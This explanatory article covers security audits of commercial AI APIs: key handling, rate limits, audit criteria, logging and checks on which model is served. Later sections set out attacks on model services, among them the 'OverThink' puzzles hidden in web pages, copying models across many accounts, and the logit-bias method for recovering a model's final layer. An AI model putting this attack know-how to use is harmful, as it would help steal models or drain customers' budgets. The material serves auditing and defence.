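# Security audits and API security requirements for commercial AI services

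## How an AI service is sold through an API, and what its access controls do

In a security audit of an AI service, auditors check evidence about the service's safeguards against written requirements and report their conclusion. Most of these services are large language models, programs that read and write text. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, run the models on computers they control and sell access to the models without giving customers a copy. The customer's software uses an application programming interface (API) to send text to the provider over the internet and receive an answer.

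Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, attribute the sale of AI through APIs to the fact that few organisations have the specialised chips, data and engineers needed to train and run a large model. Providers also have a reason to keep the model on their own systems, because anyone who holds its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without paying its maker. The provider therefore earns its money through the API, which is also how outsiders reach its systems. Laws, regulators' orders and customers' contracts can all require an audit of how well the provider protects the API.

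### One request, from the customer's program to the bill

Suppose an insurer has written a program that summarises claim letters. For each letter, the program sends a request containing a model name, an instruction, the letter's text and an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the insurer as the customer.

The key is a bearer credential. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet specification for such credentials, defines a bearer credential as one that any party who possesses it can use. The provider asks for no further proof, so anyone who copies the insurer's key can send requests in the insurer's name and at its expense. Anthropic's developer guide *Authentication* explains that keys should be kept out of web pages because any visitor can read the page's code. The insurer's web page should instead call the insurer's own server, which holds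 the key and passes the request on.

Several settings limit the damage from a leak. An Anthropic customer can set a key to expire, with presets from three hours to 30 days, or restrict it to a list of internet addresses. The customer can also disable the key. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, revocation takes effect within a few seconds. Unlike revocation, expiry works even if nobody has noticed the leak.

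Anthropic ties its newer keys to a person or to a "service account" that represents a program, and the key stops working when the customer removes that person or account. An older type of key belongs only to a workspace, a customer's separate area for one project, so it keeps working after the employee who created it has left.

Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced that an alternative to permanent keys was generally available. The insurer's program obtains an identity token from the cloud company that hosts it, then exchanges that token at Anthropic's API for a credential that soon expires. There is no permanent Claude key for a thief to copy. Anthropic cautions that if a permanent password one step earlier in the chain can produce identity tokens, a thief needs only that password.

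The request next reaches the gateway, the provider's software at the edge of its service. Zhou and colleagues divide an AI service into five layers and place authentication, rate limits, content policy and billing in this one. Authentication checks who is calling, and authorisation checks what that caller may do. A developer can tell which check failed from the error code. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a malformed, revoked or expired key produces error 401, while a valid key without permission for the resource produces error 403. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, rejects requests larger than 128 megabytes before they reach Anthropic's servers.

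If a caller names a workspace it is not authorised to enter, Anthropic returns the same "not found" error as for a workspace that does not exist, so the caller cannot use the errors to find out which workspaces are real.

Authorisation can be narrow or broad. OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* lists three settings for a user's key: All (the default), Restricted and Read Only. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a checklist from the American research organisation, calls for narrower access, with a separate key for each application and only the privileges that application needs. The insurer's program needs to send letters to a model, but not to read files that another department has stored with the provider. If its key allowed both, a thief who stole the key could read those files too.

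The service checks content at several later stages. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes input checks, which reject a faulty request with an error, from classifiers, which examine the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. The model itself may also decline in ordinary text. A cut-off answer arrives with HTTP status code 200, which normally signals success, so a security team that counts only errors will miss it.

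The model reads the letter and writes the summary. Providers measure and bill text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The machines running the model serve many customers at once and cache recently processed text to avoid repeating work. This sharing lowers the price, but it also lets information leak between customers. Zhou and colleagues cite attacks that inferred other customers' prompts from differences in response time.

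OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, and by default keeps them for up to 30 days. For customers approved for stricter terms, it leaves this content out, with some exceptions such as images that may show child abuse. This protects the insurer's claimants if someone breaks into the logs, but it also gives OpenAI less to examine when it suspects misuse. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for their own users' conduct. It also keeps a separate audit log of who changed users, keys and settings, which doesn't include the content of requests. Each response has an identification number that the insurer and OpenAI can use to find the same event in their own records.

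Finally, the provider bills the insurer for the tokens in the letter and the summary. The insurer sees only the summary and the token count, so it cannot directly check which model ran or whether the count is right.

### What an attacker could want

Zhou and colleagues define six classes of attacker. The first two are customers who only send questions and customers who upload examples to retrain a model so that it loses its restraints. The third plants instructions in web pages and files that a model will read, and the fourth watches the timing of other people's traffic. The fifth supplies tampered data or software, and the sixth is the provider itself, together with any reseller between it and the customer. A thief with a stolen key acts as a customer, because the gateway cannot distinguish the thief from the key's owner.

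| Point on the route | What is worth taking or damaging | Who might try |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's program | The API key, and with it the customer's credit and stored files | A thief who searches public code for keys; a former employee |
| Gateway | Other customers' workspaces; the availability of the service | An outsider who floods it; a customer who probes beyond its permissions |
| Content checks | The provider's rules on what the model may answer | A customer who wants forbidden answers; the author of a booby-trapped document |
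| Model | Weights; the model's skills, through its collected answers; computing time; a neighbour's prompts | A competitor; another customer on the same machines; a supplier |
| Log | Prompts and answers from many customers in one place | An intruder; an employee of the provider |
| Bill | A true count of tokens from the model the customer ordered | The provider or a reseller |

Most of the controls on the route protect the provider from its customers and from outsiders. Few protect the insurer from the provider. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences, and all those that use cryptography or hardware to protect a customer from the provider need the provider's cooperation. An insurer that wants to know who can read the log must rely on what it is told by the provider or by someone the provider has allowed to check.

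### Rate limits and the token bucket

A rate limit is a cap on how much an account may use in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the company enforces its limits with the token-bucket algorithm. The tokens in this algorithm are permits to make requests, not units of text. The bucket holds at most *b* permits and refills at a steady *r* per second until it is full. Each request uses one permit. If none are left, the request fails with error 429, usually with a note of how many seconds to wait.

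The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives an example with packets of network data. The bucket holds four permits and gains one every three milliseconds. A packet arrives every millisecond and needs one permit. The first packet leaves three permits in the bucket. A millisecond later the bucket holds 3⅓, and the second packet reduces that to 2⅓. The level keeps falling by two thirds with each packet until the sixth, which fails because only two thirds of a permit is left.

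The rule for the total follows from counting permits. In any stretch of *t* seconds a caller can use the permits that were in the bucket at the start, at most *b*, and those that arrived during the stretch, at most *rt*. So

requests in *t* seconds ≤ *b* + *rt*.

*RFC 2211*, an internet standard for network traffic, sets the same bound on the amount of data sent over any time period (Wroclawski, 1997). With *b* = 50 and *r* = 1, a caller can make 60 requests in ten seconds, 3,650 in an hour and 86,450 in a day, so the bucket size greatly affects the ten-second limit but has almost no effect on the daily one.

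A simpler design would count requests and reset the counter every minute. A caller limited to 60 requests a minute could then send 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next, or 120 in two seconds. A bucket that holds 60 requests and refills continuously would allow only 62 in that time. Anthropic warns developers that it may enforce 60 a minute as one a second, so even a short burst can fail. OpenAI counts failed requests towards the limit, so retrying too quickly makes the problem worse.

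The bound applies to one bucket. If a person controls *N* accounts, each with its own bucket, the combined limit is *N*(*b* + *rt*). At *b* = 50 and *r* = 1, collecting a million answers takes about eleven and a half days with one account, but about two and three-quarter hours with a hundred accounts collecting 10,000 answers each.

How a provider defines an account therefore matters as much as the limit itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both set limits per organisation, so an employee who creates ten keys still shares the organisation's single allowance. Someone who registers ten organisations gets ten allowances, and people trying to copy Claude have spread their requests over many accounts in this way. Anthropic may start new organisations below its standard limits and raises them as the customer builds up a history. This makes each new account less useful, but a person who opens hundreds still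 gets a separate allowance for each.

### Requests, tokens, simultaneous calls and money

Providers limit tokens as well as requests because one request may ask for a single word and the next for a summary of a 500-page file. OpenAI enforces whichever limit the caller reaches first. In the lowest of Anthropic's standard tiers, a customer of Claude Opus 5.5 may send 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens and receive 400,000 output tokens each minute. A caller who wants answers of 1,000 tokens each reaches the output limit after 400 requests, a tenth of what the request limit permits. The output limit is therefore the main constraint on someone collecting long answers to train a rival model. The request limit restricts callers who send many small requests, for instance to try thousands of variants of a question in search of one that gets past the content checks.

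Providers count tokens toward their limits differently. Anthropic counts the output tokens the model actually writes, and for most purposes ignores input it rereads from its cache. For each request, OpenAI counts either the maximum answer length the caller asked for or an estimate based on the number of characters, whichever is larger. An auditor comparing two firms' limits has to check how each firm counts tokens as well as the limits themselves.

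A cap on simultaneous calls stops a single customer from tying up the machines with slow work, which a request limit doesn't prevent. The average number of calls in progress equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average duration. At one request a second, answers that take two seconds keep two calls open and answers that take two minutes keep 120 open, but both count the same toward the request limit. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's published limits applies to batch jobs, which the provider processes when it has room. Between 200,000 and 500,000 requests may wait in the queue at once, depending on the tier. OpenAI caps the input tokens in its queue instead. It also limits how quickly heavy traffic may grow, with a rule of thumb of 50% every 15 minutes once a customer reaches a million input tokens a minute.

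None of these limits bounds the total, since *rt* grows for as long as the caller keeps going, but a spending cap does. Anthropic stops service for the rest of the calendar month when a customer reaches $500 in its Start tier, $1,000 in Build or $200,000 in Scale. Such a cap can be much tighter than a rate limit. If output tokens cost $10 per million and we ignore the cost of input, $500 buys 50 million tokens, which a caller running at 400,000 a minute uses up in a little over two hours.

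The spending cap also limits how much a thief with a stolen key can cost the customer in a month. If a company in the Scale tier normally spends $5,000 a month, a thief could spend another $195,000 before reaching the cap. Anthropic lets customers set a lower limit of their own to reduce this risk.

OpenAI gives three reasons for its rate limits: to protect against abuse such as flooding, to share access fairly and to manage the load on its servers. Preventing model copying is not one of them, so a limit may be working as intended and still do little to stop someone willing to copy a model slowly.

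### What auditors mean by a control, a criterion and a conclusion

Auditors deal with this difficulty by first insisting on a written requirement, which they call the criterion. A control is a safeguard they can test against the criterion, and evidence is what they collect in the test. The conclusion is their judgement on whether the evidence shows that the firm met the criterion.

Suppose the criterion is that a firm must disable an employee's API access within one working day of the employee's departure. The control might be that the personnel office notifies an administrator, who removes the employee's account. For evidence, the auditor gets a list of leavers from the payroll and compares their departure dates with the removal times in the administrative audit log. The conclusion may be that the firm met the requirement, did not meet it, or met it with exceptions, which the auditor describes.

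A control can fail in its design or in its operation. If the departing employee had created one of Anthropic's older workspace keys and kept a copy, the key would still work after the administrator removed the account. The firm would miss its criterion even if the administrator followed the routine for every leaver, because the routine is badly designed. A better routine would also replace any shared key that the person knew. It would fail in operation if staff did not carry it out consistently.

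An auditor can judge a control's design in a single day from documents and a demonstration, but showing that the control worked over time requires cases drawn from the whole period. Such a sample can still miss failures. If a firm forgets to remove access for one in ten people who leave, a random sample of 25 from a long list of leavers will contain no failure about 7% of the time (0.9^25 ≈ 0.07).

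The same distinction applies to the token bucket. If a gateway with *b* = 50 and *r* = 1 for each account has refused every excess request for a year, it has operated faultlessly. Its design is also sound for preventing any single account from crowding out the others, provided the machines can carry the permitted load. But the design can't prevent someone from collecting a million answers within a week, because a person with a hundred accounts can do it in an afternoon.

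People often use the word audit for other kinds of examination, such as penetration tests, in which a firm pays specialists to attack its systems and report how they got in. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there are none, since another attacker may have more time or a better idea. The testers may also never have checked whether the firm removes old keys. An auditor can still use their report as evidence, for example if the criterion requires the firm to commission a test every year and fix the weaknesses it finds.

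A model evaluation instead examines the model's behaviour. Evaluators give it questions or tasks and score the results, for example to learn whether it will help write malicious software. A model can do well on every such test even if its owner has left the customer logs open to the internet. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* puts evaluation and red-teaming (attacks by a friendly team) in one family of controls, and logging and auditing in another.

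A certification body issues a certificate after an audit to state that a firm's management system, the policies and routines by which the firm runs its security, met a named standard. Accountants issue a similar document called an attestation report. It is a signed opinion on a firm's controls and may cover their design on one date or their operation over several months. A certificate gives the conclusion without the evidence, so a customer who relies on one has to find out which criteria the auditor applied, to which part of the business, and for what dates.

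## What a security audit of a model provider examines

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is a catalogue of safeguards, or controls, that an auditor of an AI service can take criteria from. The Alliance is an American nonprofit that writes security guidance for cloud computing. The 2025 version contained 243 controls, and version 1.1, which appeared in June 2026, has 247 in 18 domains.

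The matrix extends the Alliance's older catalogue for cloud companies. According to Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 17 of the domains carry over from that catalogue, one of them under a new name, and only Model Security, with 13 controls, is new. Much of the audit of a model provider therefore covers the same ground as the audit of any cloud company, down to the locks on the data centre and the background checks on staff. By subject, the domains fall into seven groups:

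| What the auditor looks at | Domains |
|---|---|
| How the firm runs its security | Audit and assurance; governance, risk and compliance; human resources; supply chain |
| Who may do what | Identity and access management |
| Software and interfaces | Application and interface security; change control; interoperability and portability |
| Data and secret keys | Data security and privacy; cryptography and key management |
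| The model | Model security |
| Machines and buildings | Infrastructure security; data centre security; endpoint management |
| Attacks, faults and recovery | Logging and monitoring; threat and vulnerability management; incident management; business continuity |

Each control in the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) has a code and a one- or two-sentence requirement, which the auditor uses as the criterion. IAM-07, for example, requires a firm to remove or change people's access "in a timely manner". The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) add a list of things to check at a company that trains and distributes models, such as delays in removing people who worked on a model. The Alliance doesn't define "timely", so the auditor takes the time limit from the provider's own policy and has to judge whether a limit of, say, 30 days is short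 enough.

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes how a firm uses the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The firm identifies its AI systems, selects the controls that apply, puts them in place and assesses itself with a 320-question questionnaire. It can file its answers in the Alliance's registry as "STAR for AI Level 1", while Level 2 requires an outside audit. Because the firm selects the controls, an auditor also has to check which ones it left out.

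Passing such an audit doesn't show whether the firm obeys the law. Bregkou counts 85 of the 247 controls as having no counterpart in the EU AI Act, which doesn't prescribe how to secure a data centre, so a firm could comply with the Act without them.

### From the interview to the retest

For its most detailed controls, the Alliance's procedure is for the auditor to interview the people who run the control, obtain a complete list of what it should cover (the "population"), inspect a sample from that list, and then evaluate the result. If a provider lists 40 API endpoints (addresses at which its computers accept requests) but omits one left over from an old trial, the sample cannot include it. The auditor therefore compares the list with the public API documentation and records of what the provider has deployed.

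Auditors can save work by obtaining a provider's existing SOC 2 report or ISO certificate, but under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), they should confirm that it covered the systems that train and serve the models. The guidelines also require assessors to be independent of the teams that build and run the system. After the audit, the provider assigns each finding to a person or team, sets a deadline based on its risk, and retests to check whether the fix worked.

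### Who can reach the weights

Under the criterion for access to weights, people should have only the access their jobs require, privileged access should expire, and the firm should review everyone's access at least once a year. The auditor asks for the access policy, a list of the people and programs that can read the weights, the approval for each entry, the last annual review, and the log of actual use.

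The auditor's inventory has to cover every copy of the model weights, both in the provider's central store and on the machines that answer requests. The Alliance also includes in the inventory the systems that distribute and cache the weights.

If the central store's settings let 60 accounts read the weights but the provider can produce approvals for only 52, the auditor asks about the other eight. The auditor then samples reads from the log and checks that each account had permission on the day of the read. The auditor also picks some temporary permissions and checks that they ended on time. The Alliance also tells auditors to ensure that nobody can access both the raw training data and the production models.

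A provider fails the audit if a researcher could still read the model weights six months after changing teams. It also fails if several engineers share one account, because the log then can't show which of them opened the weights.

Two of the Model Security controls protect the weights from tampering. The provider computes a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. It compares this hash with the original at least once a year and whenever the model changes hands. It also signs the file so recipients can check where it came from. Neither measure detects theft, because copying the file does not change it. To detect copying, the provider needs the access log and alerts on large transfers. RAND also recommends letting people and programs access the weights only through a software interface, which makes the file harder to copy.

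### API keys and other customers' files

The auditor starts with AIS-08 for API authentication, which requires measures to secure APIs, including key management. IAM-13 requires privileged users to log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Programs must use digital certificates or something equally secure.

An ordinary API key may not meet that standard, because a program sends the key with every request, whereas a certificate lets it prove that it holds a secret without sending the secret. The Alliance's auditing guidelines accept "other strong credentials", so the auditor has to decide whether an API key qualifies, and should at least check for measures that limit the damage from a leak, such as expiry and fast revocation.

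The auditor requests the rules for issuing and revoking keys, the list of endpoints, the gateway's settings, and a sample of logs and crash reports. With a test account, the auditor can send each endpoint a request with no key, one with an expired key, and one with a valid key that lacks the necessary permission. The endpoint should reject all three. The auditor also revokes a working key, measures how long it continues to work, and searches the logs for text in the format of a key. A single endpoint that accepts a request without a key is a failure, as is a complete key in a crash report, where any engineer investigating the crash could copy it.

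A service can pass these tests and still expose one customer's data to another. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranks this flaw first in its 2023 list for APIs and calls it broken object-level authorisation. An "object" is any stored item, such as a file or a conversation.

Suppose the insurer uploads a claim letter and receives the identifier file-1041. Another customer, using their own valid key, requests file-1041. The gateway accepts the key and confirms that this customer may read files. If the software then fetches the letter without checking who owns it, the other customer can read it, and can try file-1042 and file-1043 next. Long random identifiers would be harder to guess, but anyone who found one in a log or an email could still use it.

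To test whether one customer can reach another's data, the auditor opens two test accounts, uploads a file with one and tries to read, change and delete it with the other. The auditor then repeats the attempts with stored conversations, batch results and customised models. The service fails if any attempt succeeds. The test also helps meet the matrix's control on keeping customers apart, under which a provider should periodically check that nobody can cross the boundary between them.

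Shared caches can leak information between customers even when the provider checks who owns each file, because the attacker never requests the file. In an audit cited by Zhou and colleagues, Gu and colleagues examined 17 commercial API providers in late 2024 and detected prompt caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache between users. When a customer sends a text that another customer has recently sent, the reply comes faster, which reveals that someone has already used that text. An auditor can test for this with two accounts and a program that times the replies.

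### Rate limits and unbounded consumption

An auditor can draw the criterion for rate limits from several controls. AIS-08 includes protection against model theft. The control on isolated environments for AI tools covers caps on tokens, computing power and running time, and another control covers monitoring for abnormal spikes in use. None of these controls sets a maximum number of requests, so the auditor again relies on the provider's policy and published limits.

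OWASP's API list includes unrestricted resource consumption. Its 2025 list for language-model applications includes a broader risk, unbounded consumption, which covers both running up someone's bill and copying a model through its API. If the insurer puts a chatbot on its website, a visitor could run a script all night that asks for the longest possible answers. At 400,000 output tokens a minute and $10 per million tokens, the insurer would pay $4 a minute, or $1,920 in eight hours, unless a spending cap stopped the script sooner. Every request would carry the insurer's valid key and stay within the insurer's rate limit, so the insurer needs its own limit for each visitor to prevent this.

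A request limit is even less help when an attacker can make a single request use much more computation. "OverThink" describes an attack that hides puzzles in a web page the model will read. The model works through the puzzles before giving the same answer it would have given without them. On one set of questions, this took up to 46 times as long.

The auditor asks for the gateway's configuration, the list of customers with raised limits and the approval for each, and a log of rejected requests. The test can use the token bucket from the previous section, which holds 50 permits and gains one a second. If a test account that has been idle sends 100 requests at once, about 50 should succeed. About 50 should also succeed if the idle account sends 1,000 requests at once, 100 with each of ten keys from the same organisation. If about 500 succeed instead, the provider is enforcing the limit for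 each key, and a policy of one limit per organisation has failed in operation.

A limit can pass this test and still be poorly designed. If the provider's policy names the limit as a protection against model theft, the auditor has to ask how the provider would detect one person using a hundred accounts. A provider that can't answer falls short on that part of AIS-08, even if its gateway counts reliably.

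RAND's guide, which matches recommended controls to the OWASP lists, supports this reading. It lists a cap on requests from each source as a control for resource consumption, automated abuse of business functions and "model denial of service", but not for model theft. Its measures against theft are access controls, a separate token for each application, monitoring for misuse, and controls on the interface to the weights. RAND used an earlier edition of OWASP's list for language models, in which LLM10 was Model Theft. In the 2025 edition, LLM10 is Unbounded Consumption, so an audit report that cites the code without the year is ambiguous.

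### Grading a limit from 0 to 3

Pass or fail is a coarse result when one provider has a crude limit and another a sophisticated one. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, grade 62 controls on a four-point scale. Three of them concern the matters above:

| Score | Rate limit | Access control | Abuse detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
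| 1 | A fixed limit | Basic authentication | An alarm at a set threshold |
| 2 | A limit for each customer | Permissions by role or scope | Links several signals |
| 3 | A limit that adapts | Minimum necessary access and a second login factor | Deals with or isolates the caller automatically |

The assessor must base each score on something another person can inspect, such as the gateway's configuration file. A control with no visible evidence scores 0. Two assessors with the same files should therefore reach the same result, but a firm that keeps its evidence private will look less secure than it is.

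Huang and colleagues then combine the scores to estimate the feasibility of each of 54 attack techniques, from 0 (least feasible) to 3 (most feasible). The techniques come from ATLAS, the American nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. For attacks that extract a model through its API, they suggest treating access control and rate limiting as core defences and monitoring as a supporting one. Suppose access control scores 3 and monitoring 2, and each defence depends on a single control. With no rate limit, feasibility is 3, because one missing core defence produces the worst grade. A fixed limit lowers it to 2, a limit for each customer to 1 and an adaptive limit to 0.

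The result depends heavily on how the assessor combines the scores. Huang and colleagues tested the method on five open-source projects and calculated the effect of raising a set of controls to the top score. Under their standard rule, the projects' total risk scores fell by between 7% and 18%. Under a stricter rule, which rates each defence by its weakest related control, all five projects had the worst possible total both before and after the improvements.

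The rate-limit scale also doesn't account for how many accounts one person can open, so a per-customer limit scores 2 even if someone can get around it with a hundred accounts. A limit that adapts only to server load might score 3 and leave the same gap. The abuse-detection score is more relevant here, since a provider can find connected accounts by linking signals such as payment details and similar questions. An auditor concerned about copying should read both scores.

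### Logs

The Alliance has 16 controls on logging and monitoring. A provider must define which events it records and review that definition every year. It must record the inputs and outputs of its models, protect the records from changes and deletion, and respond to suspicious patterns. The auditor asks for the written definition, sample entries, a list of who can read or delete them, the rules that trigger alerts, and records of how staff responded to each alert.

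To test the logs, the auditor sends a request that contains an unusual phrase, notes the time, and asks the provider to find the entry. It should show which account sent the request, when it arrived and which model version produced the response. The bill should include the same request. The auditor also sends a request with a revoked key to check that the log includes failures. In a test environment, the auditor then uses an ordinary engineer's account to try to delete a log entry. The attempt should fail and raise an alert.

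The provider fails if log entries are missing, if logging stopped for six hours and nobody noticed, or if its clocks disagree by several minutes, since investigators could then put events in the wrong order. RAND links regular monitoring of the interface to all ten entries on OWASP's API list, but monitoring only helps if someone reads the alerts. To check the response to attacks, the auditor can pick 25 alerts from the past year and look for evidence that someone reviewed each one.

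RAND also calls for tamper-evident logs. One way to build them is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the provider should regularly store the latest hash somewhere the log's administrators can't change it.

Thorough logging conflicts with privacy. The logging requirement covers the content of all inputs, yet the Alliance also asks auditors to check that the logs don't capture sensitive information without a clear need. If a customer's contract forbids the provider from keeping prompts, the auditor can check only details such as the time and the account. Company policy may also forbid auditors from opening customers' logs to see whether sensitive data has been removed. In that case, the Alliance tells them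 to cite the policy and skip the step, and suggests using a test environment instead. This would show the auditor how the system treats test data, but it may treat the insurer's letters differently.

### Which model answered, and how many tokens it used

The insurer also wants to know that the provider ran the model it ordered and charged for the right number of tokens. Zhou and colleagues call this service integrity. In their formal definition, a service has to meet two conditions for every request *x*:

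*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ *ε* and *c*(*S*, *x*) = *π*(*τ*(*x*)).

A language model can give different answers to the same request *x*, some more often than others. *M*\*(*x*) is the distribution of answers from the model named in the contract, and *S*(*x*) is the distribution from whatever the provider actually runs. The distance *D* between the two distributions must not exceed *ε*, a small allowance for harmless differences between machines. The bill *c* must equal the published price *π* of the tokens actually used, *τ*(*x*).

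A customer can't tell from a single answer whether the provider ran the right model or billed for the right number of tokens. A poor summary may come from a cheaper model, or it may be an unlucky result from the right one. Models that reason before they answer also produce hidden tokens, often more than ten times as many as the visible ones, and the customer pays for these without being able to see them.

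Statistical tests can help check which model a provider is serving. Gao and colleagues audited nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models in mid-2024. Since Meta publishes the weights, they could put the same prompts to the published model and to each company's API and compare the answers. The answers differed at 11 of 31 endpoints. Customers of those endpoints weren't getting the published model, though this doesn't prove fraud, since a company may have compressed the model to save money or configured it differently. The test used about ten answers per prompt and had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations. It doesn't check whether customers are billed correctly. If a model's weights are secret, a customer can only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones.

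Researchers have paid little attention to service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. Zhou and colleagues classified 120 studies by the security goal they addressed, and only 16 (13.3%) dealt with these topics, while 53 (44.2%) dealt with whether a model follows its rules. Fifty of the studies proposed defences, but none of those defences aimed to keep a service available or limit its costs. The real imbalance may be larger, because Zhou and colleagues tried to find every study on the neglected topics but took only a representative selection on model behaviour.

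Written requirements have the same gap. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including OWASP's list of language-model risks, ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act. None requires a provider to let customers check which model answered them or whether the token count on the bill is correct. Several protect providers against malicious model files from suppliers, but they don't protect customers against a dishonest provider. A provider could therefore pass an audit under any of them and still bill the insurer for a model it didn't run.

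Zhou and colleagues included the Cloud Security Alliance's list of threats in their comparison, but not its AI Controls Matrix. The matrix comes closer because it includes hashes, signatures and a record of the model version behind each output. But API customers can't check a signature themselves because they never receive the model file. An auditor inside the provider could check on the customer's behalf by sending requests from a test account, finding the model version in the log, comparing the hash of the file on the serving machine with that of the signed original, and recounting the tokens, including hidden ones. The matrix lists a right to audit among the terms that service agreements must cover, so a large customer could ask for this test in its contract.

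## Recovering part of a model's weights through its API (2024)

Access controls on weight files don't prevent people from learning about the weights through the API's replies. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used API requests to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models and the size of one dimension of that layer in three more. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and OpenAI, and attacked only models that OpenAI had cleared for the test. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before the paper appeared.

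### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, also called a logit. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so each step produces about 100,000 scores. The model turns these into probabilities that add up to 1, then usually draws the next token at random according to them. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the logarithm of its probability is

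*y*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The second term is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores. Early APIs often returned log-probabilities for the most likely tokens because developers use them for tasks such as classifying texts or detecting passages that a model memorised in training.

The scores come from the final layer. The layers before it condense the prompt into a hidden vector *g*, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the hidden dimension. The final layer multiplies this vector by a weight matrix *W*, which has *d* columns and one row for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary:

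*z* = *Wg*.

*V* is usually much larger than *d*, and the attack depends on this difference. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, *V* is 32,000 and *d* is 4,096.

### What a table of scores reveals

Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. An attacker sends it three prompts:

| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt 1, *g* = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, *g* = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, *g* = (5, 5) |
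|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Token C's score for the first prompt, for example, is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. The attacker sees the scores but not *W* or the hidden vectors.

The third column of scores is twice the first plus the second. A fourth prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because every hidden vector with two entries is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The rank of a table is the number of columns left after removing, one at a time, any column that is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 2, which is the hidden dimension. Four columns of four numbers would have rank 4 if none were a mixture of the others.

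For a real model, the attacker puts the score columns from *n* prompts side by side in a table *Q* = *WH*, where *H* contains the *n* hidden vectors. Since *H* has only *d* rows, the rank of *Q* can't exceed *d*, and it equals *d* if the prompts are varied enough and no column of *W* is redundant. The attacker needs more than *d* prompts to find *d*. After only two prompts to the tiny model, for example, a rank of 2 would fit any hidden dimension of 2 or more.

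Rounding errors complicate the count because they keep a column from being an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the table's singular values, which measure how strongly it varies in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop in those values. In tests on six open models, this method gave the hidden dimension to within one for five. For GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 instead of 768 because the variation in 11 directions was too small to detect after rounding.

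The attacker can also use the scores to reconstruct *W*, but only up to an unknown linear transformation. In the example, the attacker could take the first two score columns as a substitute for *W*, with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). With hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), this substitute produces exactly the scores in the table. In general, the attacker obtains *WM*, where *M* is some invertible *d* × *d* matrix, and hidden vectors *M*⁻¹*g* give the same scores as before:

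(*WM*)(*M*⁻¹*g*) = *Wg*.

Sending more prompts doesn't reveal which version of *W* is right. Carlini and colleagues proved that one can change *W* in a transformer, the standard design for language models, and adjust the earlier layers so that every output stays the same.

### Getting the scores out of the API

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower a token's score by up to 100 points. Developers used it to steer answers, for instance towards a fixed set of labels.

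Carlini and colleagues used the bias to bring unlikely tokens into view. They kept the likeliest token as a reference and added a large bias *B* to four others, so that all five appeared in the reply. For each of the four,

*z*ᵢ − *z*₀ = *y*ᵢ − *y*₀ − *B*,

where 0 marks the reference token. If *B* is 20, the boosted token's log-probability is −0.5 and the reference token's is −12.5, then the boosted token's original score was 8 points below the reference. Repeating this with four new tokens at a time reveals the whole column of scores for one prompt.

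The results for OpenAI's models were:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions. For ada and babbage, the recovered layer closely matched the real one after the researchers corrected for *M*, which required comparing the recovered layer with the true weights. They did not extract the other three layers, to protect them.

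At OpenAI's request, they also kept the dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models secret. This achieved little, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta had independently found the same weakness. Their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's dimension at about 4,096 and put the cost at under $1,000.

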